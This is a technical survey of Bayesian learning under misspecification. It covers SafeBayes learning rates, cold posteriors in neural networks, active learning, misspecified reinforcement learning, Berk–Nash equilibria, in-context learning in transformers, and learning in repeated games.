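Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show what can happen when we care about another kind of error. They simulate a regression problem in which the learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 input variables and doesn't know how many of them matter. Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise, except that half of the data points are "easy", with all inputs and Y exactly zero. The learner's models assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere, so the class is misspecified, though it still contains the true relation between the inputs and the average of Y.

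The posterior favours models with far too many variables, even though the easy points lie exactly on the right line. Up to about 100 observations, its squared error is around three times that of the best model in the class. The same learner does very well without the easy points, when the model is correct. With them, it eventually recovers, but this takes much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many variables it might never recover. Their simulations don't prove this, but Grünwald and John Langford had proved such a failure in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

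This happens because an average of wrong models can be closer to the truth than any single one, as with the even mixture of the two coins. In the regression, averaging the overly complex models gives a forecast with very little variance at the easy points, which greatly reduces the log loss there. The forecast is worse at the other points, but the log loss added there is smaller than the reduction at the easy points. The learner therefore has a lower log loss than the best single model but a much higher squared error.

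The data can reveal this kind of failure. If the prior and the models were correct, the probability that the mixture beats the true model by K nats or more would be at most e^(−K). In the simulation, the mixture is over 30 nats ahead of the best single model after about 90 observations. Under the learner's assumptions, such a lead has a probability below e^(−30).

### Lowering the learning rate

The repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

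$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid z_{1:n})\ \propto\ \pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n f_\theta(z_i)^{\eta}.$$

Here π is the prior and f is the probability that model θ gives to an observation. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. In the earlier example, where the assumed variance was 1 and the true variance was 4, η = 1/4 makes the credible interval the right width. But Jewson points out that one learning rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter in a model with several.

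We can't choose η by picking the value whose averaged forecasts have the lowest log loss, because that score rewards the very mixtures that cause the problem. The SafeBayes method of Grünwald and van Ommen instead scores a forecaster who draws one model at random from the posterior before each observation and predicts with it alone. SafeBayes picks the η that minimizes this forecaster's expected total loss:

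$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid z_{1:i-1})}\big[-\log f_\theta(z_i)\big].$$

In the misspecified regression, SafeBayes needs about twice as many observations as it does with a correct model, which is reasonable because half of them are uninformative. In a variant with polynomials it chooses η ≈ 0.4. When the model is correct, it does only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment. The supporting theorem guarantees that the average of the posteriors from every step so far converges to the pseudo-true model. However, it assumes a limit on how much the models' probabilities for an observation can differ, and the regression models violate this assumption. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way.

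*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (Labarthe, 2026) offers some evidence of misspecification from real data. Latent space models place a network's members in a space and make links more likely between members that are close together. On all six real networks in the experiment, the chosen learning rate was below 1. This evidence isn't strong, because a poor prior can also favour a lower rate. Labarthe also generated the artificial networks with a rule outside the models, so the experiment has no correctly specified case for comparison.

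A lower rate doesn't help the learner watching the fair coin either. With η = 1/4, typical odds after 10,000 tosses are still around 2²⁵ to 1. The SafeBayes score has the same expected value at every rate, because both hypotheses are equally bad. This learner needs a bigger class, such as one that includes all biases between 1/3 and 2/3. Other approaches replace the single posterior with a credal set or guarantee only a bound on regret.

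### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Experiments with Bayesian neural networks found that the opposite correction can help. These networks average the forecasts of many weight settings, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, varied the temperature T in

$$p_T(\theta\mid \text{data})\ \propto\ \big(p(\text{data}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}.$$

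A posterior can be given a temperature T, with T = 1 being the ordinary posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1 and counts each observation 1/T times, whereas SafeBayes counts each observation less than once. For a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, accuracy and log loss both improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10, and even T = 0.0001 was better than T = 1. For a network that classifies film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. On both tasks, the ordinary posterior did worse than a single network trained in the usual way.

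If the data came from the prior and the model, T = 1 would be best in expectation. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior. So on real data, the prior, the likelihood or the approximation of the posterior must be at fault. Their diagnostics suggested that the approximation was accurate. They did find a problem with the prior. A typical network drawn from it put nearly all images into the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, which grew with the size of the network.

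In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) proposed that the likelihood exaggerates the noise in the labels. They observed that benchmarks like CIFAR have high-quality labels, so labelling an image a second time would tell us little. The likelihood in standard Bayesian networks allows for more disagreement between labels, so the networks learn too little from each one. Cooling corrects this by giving each label more weight. Similarly, if we estimate an average assuming a variance of 4 when it is really 1, each observation should count four times as much, so the right learning rate is 4. For one family of regression models, cooling is equivalent to changing the prior, but Adlam and colleagues found no such equivalence for classification.

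*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) likewise argues that if one thinks the model is misspecified, it isn't surprising that T < 1 helps. Wenzel and colleagues reject one of its arguments, that a simple change to the likelihood turns a cold posterior into an ordinary one. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) narrows the claim by showing that misspecification makes T < 1 help only if the ordinary posterior underfits. This explains why the repairs differ, because the regression learner with the easy points overfits.

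Another possible explanation is data augmentation, which adds flipped or cropped copies of the training images. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that cooling was unnecessary for near-optimal performance and sometimes harmful, and called the effect largely an artifact of augmentation. Augmentation can't fully explain the original results, because the film-review network had a clean likelihood without it.

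The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) treats both the prior and the inference method as possible causes, and cites work that found that the effect depends on the architecture. The effect isn't confined to image benchmarks, since in *Priors Matter* (2025), agents that learn simplified Atari games with Bayesian neural networks scored higher at lower temperatures.

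*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) strengthens the case that cooling helps because inference is inexact, at least for a common approximation that treats the weights as independent. This approximation can make forecasts too uncertain. For normal distributions, the right cold temperature restores the exact Bayesian forecasts, so the posterior may be fine and cooling only corrects the approximation. But Wenzel and colleagues sampled from the posterior without assuming independence, so that assumption doesn't explain their result.

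Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, found a related problem in networks that predict properties of molecules. The posterior covered only the last layer's weights and again assumed independence. As the training data grew from 1% to 20% of the dataset, this posterior became about twice as wide while the forecasts became more certain. The earlier layers had learned to rely on the weights with the least uncertainty. A posterior over a network's weights may therefore be a poor guide to how certain its forecasts are.

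A cold posterior can thus have several causes, and only some concern the hypothesis class. A network might represent the right label for every image and still do better at a low temperature because its likelihood assumes too much noise.

### Learners that choose their data

In active learning, unlike the settings discussed so far, the learner's beliefs affect the data. The learner chooses which inputs to observe, usually the ones that should be most informative according to its model.

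Suppose the true relation is y = x², inputs between −1 and 1 are equally common in use, and the learner can only fit straight lines. The best line is flat at 1/3, with a mean squared error of 0.089. If the truth were a line, the most informative inputs would be the two ends, so the learner measures only there. It finds y = 1 at both ends and fits a flat line at 1. This line matches every measurement, and more measurements at the ends wouldn't change it, but its mean squared error in use is 0.533, six times that of the best line.

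Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split this kind of error into parts. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best function in the class for the inputs met in use, and f̂ the function learned. Averaging over those inputs,

$$\mathbb E(\hat f-f^*)^2=\mathbb E(\bar f-f^*)^2+\mathbb E(\hat f-\bar f)^2+2\,\mathbb E(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f).$$

For the line, the three terms are 0.089, 0.444 and 0. The last term is zero in linear regression, but in general it can be positive or negative. When it is positive, the learner's estimation error is in the same direction as the error due to its class and makes that error larger.

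Tang and colleagues also bound the error of a learner that picks the best-fitting function from a finite class F. All functions and outcomes must lie between −y and y, and every input must have some chance of selection. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

$$C\left(B^2+\frac{224\,y^2\ln(|F|/\delta)}{3n}-2A\right).$$

B is the best function's largest error at any input, and C is the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency in the training data. A is the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the training inputs, and this version holds when A is negative. With more data the middle term vanishes, but CB² remains. If the learner of lines took 1% of its inputs at random from the whole range and the rest at the ends, C would be 100. In a realizable problem B and A are zero, so enough data can overcome even a large C. Tang and colleagues propose a method that also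 favours representative inputs, and in their experiments it did better than choosing by informativeness alone.

### Slightly wrong features in reinforcement learning

An agent that acts for reward has a harder problem, because even small errors in predicting every action's reward can make the best action hard to find. Suppose each action is described by d numbers, called features, and some weighted sum of these features predicts every action's reward to within ε. If ε were zero and rewards had no noise, trying d well-chosen actions would reveal all the rewards.

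Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Give each action a feature vector of length 1, chosen so that the inner product of any two is between −ε and ε. A linear model with the rewarded action's vector as its weights predicts that action's reward exactly and every other reward to within ε. The features are nearly right, but each failed attempt returns 0 and rules out only the action tried. About e^(dε²/4) such vectors can fit in d dimensions. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 70 billion actions, and the agent has to try a large share of them to have a good chance of finding the reward.

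Simon Du, Sham Kakade, Ruosong Wang and Lin Yang extended this to sequential problems in 2019. Their environment is a binary tree with H decisions, in which a weighted sum of d features predicts the future reward of every policy to within ε. They proved that the number of attempts needed to find a policy that earns at least half of the best possible reward can grow exponentially in the smaller of H and dε², up to constants.

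In 2020, Tor Lattimore, Csaba Szepesvári and Gellért Weisz showed that agents can do better if they aim for a less ambitious goal. When there is a single choice to make, an agent with d features can try only slightly more than d actions and find one whose reward is within a constant times ε√d of the best. If ε = 0.01, ε√d is 0.1 with 100 features, but it is 1 with 10,000 features, which guarantees nothing if rewards are between 0 and 1. A learner that only predicts rewards with the same features could have an error of 0.01 in both cases.

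Over n rounds with k possible actions, their bound on regret is of order

$$\sqrt{dn\log k}+\varepsilon n\sqrt d\,\log n .$$

The first term would remain even if the features were perfect, but its average per round goes to zero as n grows. The second comes from misspecification and grows at least in proportion to n. For sequential problems where the agent can query a simulator, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most of order ε√d/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1,000. No policy can be worth more than 100 if each reward is at most 1, so this bound is also uninformative.

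### When beliefs and actions have to fit each other

The pseudo-true model depends on which data the learner sees, and an agent's actions affect that. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo built an equilibrium concept on this in 2016. If an agent takes action x with frequency σ(x), the divergence of model θ from the truth is

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,K\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

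where p gives the true probabilities of the outcomes and q the model's. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each agent's beliefs put weight only on models that minimize this divergence, and each agent's actions are a best response to those beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that such an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes and the models form a closed, bounded set on which their predictions vary continuously, with some further technical conditions. They also prove that if learning agents' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

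In one of their examples, adapted from Yaw Nyarko, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 42 minus 4 times the price, which gives 34 sales at the low price and 2 at the high price. The low price is better, with average revenue of 68 against 20. The seller believes that average sales are a minus b times the price, but only considers values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5, which exclude the true values of 42 and 4.

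If the seller always charges 2, the model that best fits the sales is a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts 10 sales and revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the seller raises the price. Once the seller has charged 10 for long enough, the best-fitting models predict revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so the seller lowers the price again. Neither price is stable, and in the only Berk–Nash equilibrium the seller charges 2 in 35 of every 36 rounds and 10 in the other. The seller's model is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts the same revenue at both prices.

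The loss is small here, about 2% of revenue. But the seller can't correct the mistake from sales data, because each price produces sales that make the other price look better. In a game where several players have misspecified models, each player's actions also change what the others observe, so one player's best-fitting model depends on what all the others believe.

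## What can a trained model learn from its context when the task was not in its training data?

A language model with frozen weights can learn a new task from its prompt. Given ten made-up words with their plurals and an eleventh word without one, it will often produce the missing plural by following the same pattern. This is called in-context learning, and the relevant hypothesis class is the set of in-context predictors.

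### Why training favours Bayesian forecasts

Suppose a network trains on many short sequences of coin tosses. Half come from the 1/3 coin and half from the 2/3 coin, and the sequences aren't labeled by coin. Out of 1,800 sequences, about 600 from the 2/3 coin and 300 from the 1/3 coin begin with a head. Of these 900, about 500 have a second head, 400 from the 2/3 coin and 100 from the 1/3 coin. The forecast with the lowest loss after one head is therefore 500/900, or 5/9, which is what the two-coin learner got from Bayes' rule. The network doesn't need a list of hypotheses to make this forecast, since it only has to match the frequencies in its training data.

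The same argument works for any mixture of tasks. Let each training sequence come from a task θ drawn from a distribution π, and let P be the probability that a task gives to a sequence. Averaged over tasks, the probabilities are

$$Q(x_{1:t})=\int P_\theta(x_{1:t})\,\pi(d\theta),\qquad Q(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{Q(x_{1:t+1})}{Q(x_{1:t})}=\int P_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\,\pi(d\theta\mid x_{1:t}).$$

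The last expression is the posterior predictive, with the training mixture as the prior. For any network M, as Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, set out, the expected training loss at each step is

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log M(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\big]=\mathbb E\big[-\log Q(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\big]+\mathbb E\big[K\big(Q(\cdot\mid x_{1:t}),\,M(\cdot\mid x_{1:t})\big)\big].$$

The network can't affect the first term on the right. The second is a KL divergence, which is zero only if the network's forecast equals the posterior predictive on essentially every context that occurs in training. Lowering the loss therefore moves the network towards Bayesian forecasts, as far as its architecture and training allow.

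Such a network behaves as if it started from a distribution over tasks, which is its implicit prior. Realizability then means that the implicit prior gives weight to the task in the prompt. If a share w of the training sequences came from exactly this task, the ln(1/w) bound applies to a perfect imitator of Q.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that this explains in-context learning in language models. They treated the training documents as a mixture of hidden concepts, and the prompt as evidence about which concept its examples share. Their guarantees apply to artificial documents generated by hidden Markov models (simple random processes with an unobserved state) and hold as the number of examples approaches infinity.

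In the same year, Samuel Müller and colleagues turned the idea into a method. They chose a prior, drew artificial datasets from it and trained a transformer to predict held-out values. This prior-data fitted network takes a real dataset as its context and returns an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single pass. We know the network's training mixture exactly because the researchers wrote the program that generates it.

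### How close trained networks come

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) splits a network's expected squared error into two parts. The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and that of the Bayes predictor for the training mixture. The posterior variance is the error the Bayes predictor makes because a few examples don't fully determine the task. Better training can reduce the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which only more examples in the prompt can reduce.

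They bound the gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most of order

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N,$$

where N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, m the number of features the network computes, d the number of inputs plus one, and α (at most 1) a measure of how smoothly the Bayes predictor depends on the examples. With the best choice of m, the first two terms together shrink as (pN) to the power −2α/(d + 2α). For eight inputs and α = 1 this exponent is −2/11, so halving those terms takes about 45 times as much data. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights that fit the data best, which gradient descent may not do.

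Wakayama and Suzuki then trained an ordinary GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems whose exact Bayes predictor they could calculate. The gap between the network and this predictor generally shrank as N or p grew. A formula based on the product pN explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, whereas formulas using only N or only p explained 3% and 2%. They think this supports the general form of the bound but not its exponents. With enough training, the network's error closely followed that of the Bayes predictor, and after a few examples it approached that of a predictor given the problem's family (linear or non-linear). This fast convergence matches their theory, which predicts that the error from not knowing the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example carries some evidence about the family.

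However, the gap is an average over the training mixture, so a small gap still allows large errors on rare tasks.

Rare tasks are also a difficulty in the theory of Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*. Their transformer trains on simulated datasets and then estimates quantities such as the average effect of a treatment, with a confidence region. The guarantee allows the test populations to have a different distribution ν from the training prior π, but the chi-squared distance between the two must stay bounded. When there are countably many populations, this distance is

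$$\chi^2(\nu\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_\theta\frac{\nu(\theta)^2}{\pi(\theta)}-1 .$$

If every test comes from one fixed population with prior weight w, the distance is 1/w − 1, which is infinite if w = 0. Even within the allowed distance, the guarantee holds for all but a vanishing share of populations. Yan and colleagues show that a guarantee for a single fixed population, covering every network with near-minimum training loss, would need a number of simulated datasets that grows exponentially with the complexity of the prior.

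Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on flips of coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on flips of coins with any bias between 0 and 1. They tested both on the same sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on only those two biases had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other network. The corresponding Bayes predictors differed by 2.290 bits.

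Structure that isn't visible in the symbols was harder for networks to learn. In one experiment, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of values, the first with two possibilities and the second with eight. Each part of the pair follows its own Markov chain, in which the next value depends only on the current one. Labels are assigned to pairs differently in every sequence, so a predictor has to learn the assignment again each time.

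After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes predictor that knows this set-up loses 0.038 bits per token more than a predictor that also knows the sequence's own parameters. Eight-layer transformers lost 0.040 bits more than this second predictor. Two-layer transformers, which also had less training, lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits more in two runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayes predictor that ignores the pairs. Every training sequence had the pair structure, so the two-layer networks' poor forecasts can't be explained by its being missing from the training mixture.

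### Tasks outside the training mixture

Feder and Urbanke also tested what happens when the source of the prompt is outside the training family. Here there were 64 labels, each standing for a pair of eight-valued symbols, and the assignment of labels to pairs was the same in all training sequences. For the test they shuffled the labels, so that the two parts of each pair, read according to the old assignment, no longer followed independent chains. The Bayes predictor for the training family can only fit a product of two chains. Its excess loss per token therefore tends to

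$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where (U, V) is the current pair, (U′, V′) the next one, and H the average uncertainty, in bits, about the symbols before the bar given those after it. This is the KL divergence of the pseudo-true model from the shuffled source.

In the harder of two settings, the formula gives an excess of 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the Bayes predictor's excess was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. On a geometric average, the transformer gave the actual next token about a fifth of its true probability, and a longer prompt would hardly have helped. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to show a similar lasting excess on unfamiliar text because of their training family, however long the prompt.

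In a second test, the source changed partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. The transformer adapted about as slowly as a Bayesian predictor that assigns zero probability to such a change. When both chains changed, the transformer's extra loss at token 1,024 was 0.350 bits, compared with a predicted 0.345.

In both tests the network did badly in the way a misspecified Bayesian would, but experiments on linear regression gave a different result. In these experiments, each task is a list of weights w. The prompt contains inputs x with outputs y equal to the weighted sum w·x, sometimes with added noise, and the network must predict the output for a new input.

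Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers in 2023 on a fixed pool of such tasks and tested them on new ones. The Bayes predictor for the pool assigns zero probability to any other task, so on a new task it can only average the pool tasks that fit best. Transformers trained on small pools behaved like this predictor. Once the pool size passed a threshold, somewhere above ten thousand tasks in the main experiments, they behaved much more like ridge regression, which is the Bayes predictor for a normal prior over all possible weights, including those outside the pool.

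The two predictors still differ greatly at that threshold. If a pool has 16,000 tasks, each with eight weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, the weight vectors have a length of about 2.8, and the task in the pool closest to a typical new task is about 1 away from it. Predicting with that closest task gives a mean squared error of about 1, while ordinary least squares, with 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, has an error of about 0.3. So the networks trained on large pools succeeded on new tasks because they did not match the best predictor for their own training data.

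Those new tasks came from the same distribution as the pool. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead excluded a whole region of tasks from training. Their tasks are weight vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. They drew training tasks only from the cap of vectors within an angle φ of one pole. They trained 12 transformers, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each on tasks from all over the sphere, with 50 examples per prompt.

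Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they predicted about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, the switch between these two patterns came at about 135°. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more did better near the opposite pole than their training region would suggest, though far from perfectly.

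The Bayes predictor for the cap can't do this. Goddard and colleagues observe that it can at best settle on the task in the cap closest to the true one. If the cap extends to 120° and the true task is at the opposite pole, the closest task in the cap is 60° away. Predicting with that task gives a mean squared error of 1, the same as always predicting zero. They conclude that the networks could beat this predictor only because they had failed to fit it, and they leave open which prior, if any, would reproduce what the networks did.

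The change came at about the same angle in three dimensions as in ten, even though a 120° cap contains only 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The small size of the excluded region in ten dimensions therefore seems unlikely to explain the change. The number of layers made no difference to the angle either. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions for a classification problem and when the tasks were small non-linear networks, though at other angles in some cases.

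Training can produce a network that isn't the best predictor for its training data, because the training loss constrains the network only on contexts that occur in training. In the noisy version of the experiment, suppose a context contains 50 examples from a task whose closest neighbour in the cap is at distance 1. These examples are typically about e¹⁰⁰ times less probable under the neighbour than under the true task. Training will never include such a context, so it doesn't directly determine the network's forecasts there.

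Inside the cap, the two solutions also have similar training loss. Without noise, ten examples determine the ten weights, so least squares and the Bayes predictor are both exact from that point on. Knowing about the cap helps only in shorter contexts, where networks trained on narrow caps did beat least squares. This advantage shrinks as the cap widens, which may be why networks trained on wider caps learn a general solution.

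With shuffled labels, no general solution is as easy. A predictor without the pair structure must estimate 4,032 free transition probabilities, compared with 112 for two separate chains, and each label appears only about 16 times on average in 1,024 tokens. This difficulty could explain why those transformers followed the Bayes predictor so closely outside their training family, although neither experiment tests this directly.

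We therefore can't tell whether a network will succeed at a task just from whether the task was in its training mixture. Goddard's networks succeeded on tasks that had no weight in the mixture, and Feder and Urbanke's two-layer networks missed structure that was in every training sequence.

Transformers succeed outside the mixture only for some kinds of change. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by others in which transformers largely failed when the distribution of inputs changed or when the relation between inputs and outputs took a different form. Transformers also failed on tasks at right angles to all the training tasks. The number of training tasks also matters. In a grid of 480 networks trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, Goddard and colleagues found three regimes. Some networks did well only on their training tasks, some also did well on new tasks inside the cap, and some did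 well on tasks from the whole sphere. The last group needed both a wide cap and enough training tasks.

Including more unusual tasks in training can prepare a model for them. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) studies how the tails of the training mixture affect this. A standard normal prior gives a task at 10 a density e⁵⁰ times lower than a task at 0. For a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the factor is only about e⁷, so a model needs far fewer examples to overcome it. The paper's theory predicts that heavy tails make it easier to identify the right task after a shift. However, they also worsen generalization from limited training data, because rare, extreme tasks make the training sample less representative.

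### Putting the prior in the prompt

A prior-data fitted network normally has its prior fixed in its weights. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) describes a transformer that lets the user supply a prior through the prompt. The transformer first reads 20 datasets from related tasks, then the examples of the task it has to solve. In the simplest experiment, each task has eight weights, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around a common mean μ. During training, μ varies between −8 and 8. A good predictor can estimate μ from the related datasets and so work out the prior for the new task.

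For means within this range, the transformer's forecasts nearly matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses long simulation to infer μ and then the task. In a separate check on a classification version of the problem, the network's forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian who knows the correct prior than to those of a Bayesian who wrongly treats all the data as coming from one task, so the network was not merely pooling the data.

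When μ was outside the training range and the new task had few examples, the transformer's forecasts were closer to the correct ones than the hierarchical model's were. The hierarchical model gives zero weight to means beyond 8, and no amount of data can change that. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the transformer extrapolates from the priors it was trained on.

The networks' advantage over the matching Bayesian model didn't extend to every unfamiliar prior. In another experiment the weights came from Student's t-distributions, whose tails get heavier as the number of degrees of freedom falls. A network trained only on about 20 degrees of freedom still worked at 2.7, but its forecasts deteriorated at 1 and below, where the distribution has no mean. The hierarchical Bayesian model with the same training range failed in almost the same places.

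Good results near the training data can be misleading, as a test on real temperature records shows. Zhu and colleagues trained networks on the first half of 2019, holding out the last two weeks of that period for validation. Giving the network two related datasets improved its validation loss from −1.28 to −2.06 (lower is better, and this loss can be negative because it uses probability densities), but raised its mean squared error on the second half of the year from 0.007 to 1.254. When the training data covered all seasons, the related datasets helped, including on data from the following year. A network can apparently learn to rely on a connection between datasets that holds in one season but not in another.

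### Do language models update like Bayesians?

All of these networks were trained on artificial tasks or on one kind of measurement. For large language models, nobody can write down the training mixture, let alone calculate its posterior predictive. Researchers can still test whether these models have properties that any Bayesian learner of a certain kind must have.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the martingale property. Given the observations so far, a forecast for the next one should equal the forecast for any later one:

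$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k\ge1 .$$

The two-coin learner has this property. After one head, its forecast for another head is 5/9. Suppose it then samples the next toss from its own forecast and updates on the result. With probability 5/9 the toss is a head and the forecast rises to 3/5, and with probability 4/9 it is a tail and the forecast falls to 1/2. The average forecast is still 5/9 × 3/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 5/9. Data sampled from the learner's own forecast contains no new information, so on average it shouldn't change the forecast.

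Falck and colleagues show why the martingale property matters with the example of a clinical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. Suppose a company has a language model predict the missing results to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's forecasts lack the martingale property, its prediction for a given patient can depend on the order in which it fills in the others, even though the order of patients in such a trial is meaningless.

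Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three experiments with simple, known data sources. The property held over short stretches of generated data, but the forecasts drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

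That conclusion depends on which hypotheses a Bayesian may consider. The martingale property is necessary if the learner treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that reordering the observations wouldn't change their probability. But a Bayesian can also consider that a coin may wear down and land heads more and more often. The Bayesian would then give different forecasts for the next toss and the hundredth, even with perfect updating. Ordinary text contains many lists that change as they go on, so a language model could fail the test because its implicit prior includes such sources, rather than because it updates badly. The forecasts would be unreliable for the company running the trial in either case.

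Later work found the drift in the early forecasts instead. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports that the forecasts of prior-data fitted networks become slightly too certain over the first few invented observations and then satisfy the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the violation as largely transient in Llama 3.1 8B on a set of common-sense questions, where the forecasts moved significantly early on and then settled. A stable average forecast is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, so this result doesn't establish that the model had become Bayesian.

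Some methods now try to enforce Bayesian behaviour. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) needs approximately Bayesian forecasts to separate uncertainty about the task from noise in the data, so it encourages forecasts that don't depend on the order of the examples and filters out generated data that break the Bayesian assumption. *Martingale Score* (2025) extends the test to the beliefs that language models state before and after reasoning. It checks whether the initial belief predicts the direction of the change. A Bayesian's initial belief shouldn't, because it should already account for any predictable change.

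The regression experiments are relevant to language models as counterexamples to the claim that a network must fail on any task outside its training mixture, and a counterexample doesn't need to be large or realistic. But their thresholds can't yet be applied to text, because we have no agreed measure of how similar two text tasks are, and so no known equivalent of a 120° angle on a sphere of regression tasks. Feder and Urbanke tested only networks of up to 26 million parameters and sources of up to 64 symbols. They also expect the match with Bayes to break down when the training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family of sources, and text from the internet probably doesn't meet that condition.

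## Why is it hard for learning agents to include each other in their hypothesis classes?

Another learner is harder to predict than a coin because it responds to what it has seen others do. Game theorists study this problem in repeated games, where the same players play the same game in every round and observe all past actions.

A strategy in such a game specifies, for every possible history, the probability of each action in the next round. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a prior over the other's strategies. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. The discount factor δ is below 1 and is close to 1 for patient players.

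Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that if the beliefs of such players have a grain of truth, their forecasts of future play become accurate with probability one, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. More exactly, for any ε above zero, they eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

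The proof starts from merging of opinions, which makes each player's forecasts accurate along the actual path of play. Each player's strategy is then a best response to beliefs that are almost right about everything it will see, but may be badly wrong about what it won't see. For instance, a player who always cooperates for fear of retaliation never finds out whether the retaliation would have come. But we can imagine an opponent who responds to this player's deviations as the player expects, and otherwise plays as the real opponent does. Substituting this opponent for the real one doesn't change what actually happens, and it makes the player's strategy nearly a best response to its opponent's. Making this change for both players gives an approximate equilibrium with almost the same path of play.

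The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, and repeated games usually have many. It also assumes the grain of truth. The hard part is finding an interesting class of strategies that contains best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the class the other players use.

### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The class consists of "grim trigger" strategies. Each one cooperates for some number of rounds, which may be zero or infinite, and then defects forever. If the opponent defects before then, it defects forever from that point on.

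This class contains its own best responses. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects from then on, so the best response is to defect too. Before that, a player learns in each round only that the opponent has cooperated again, so the player just has to choose how many rounds to cooperate for, and every such choice is a grim-trigger strategy. For example, a player who is sure that the opponent will cooperate for exactly 10 rounds should cooperate for 9 if δ = 0.9. If both players give some weight to every strategy in the class, they have a grain of truth. They end up either both cooperating forever or both defecting forever.

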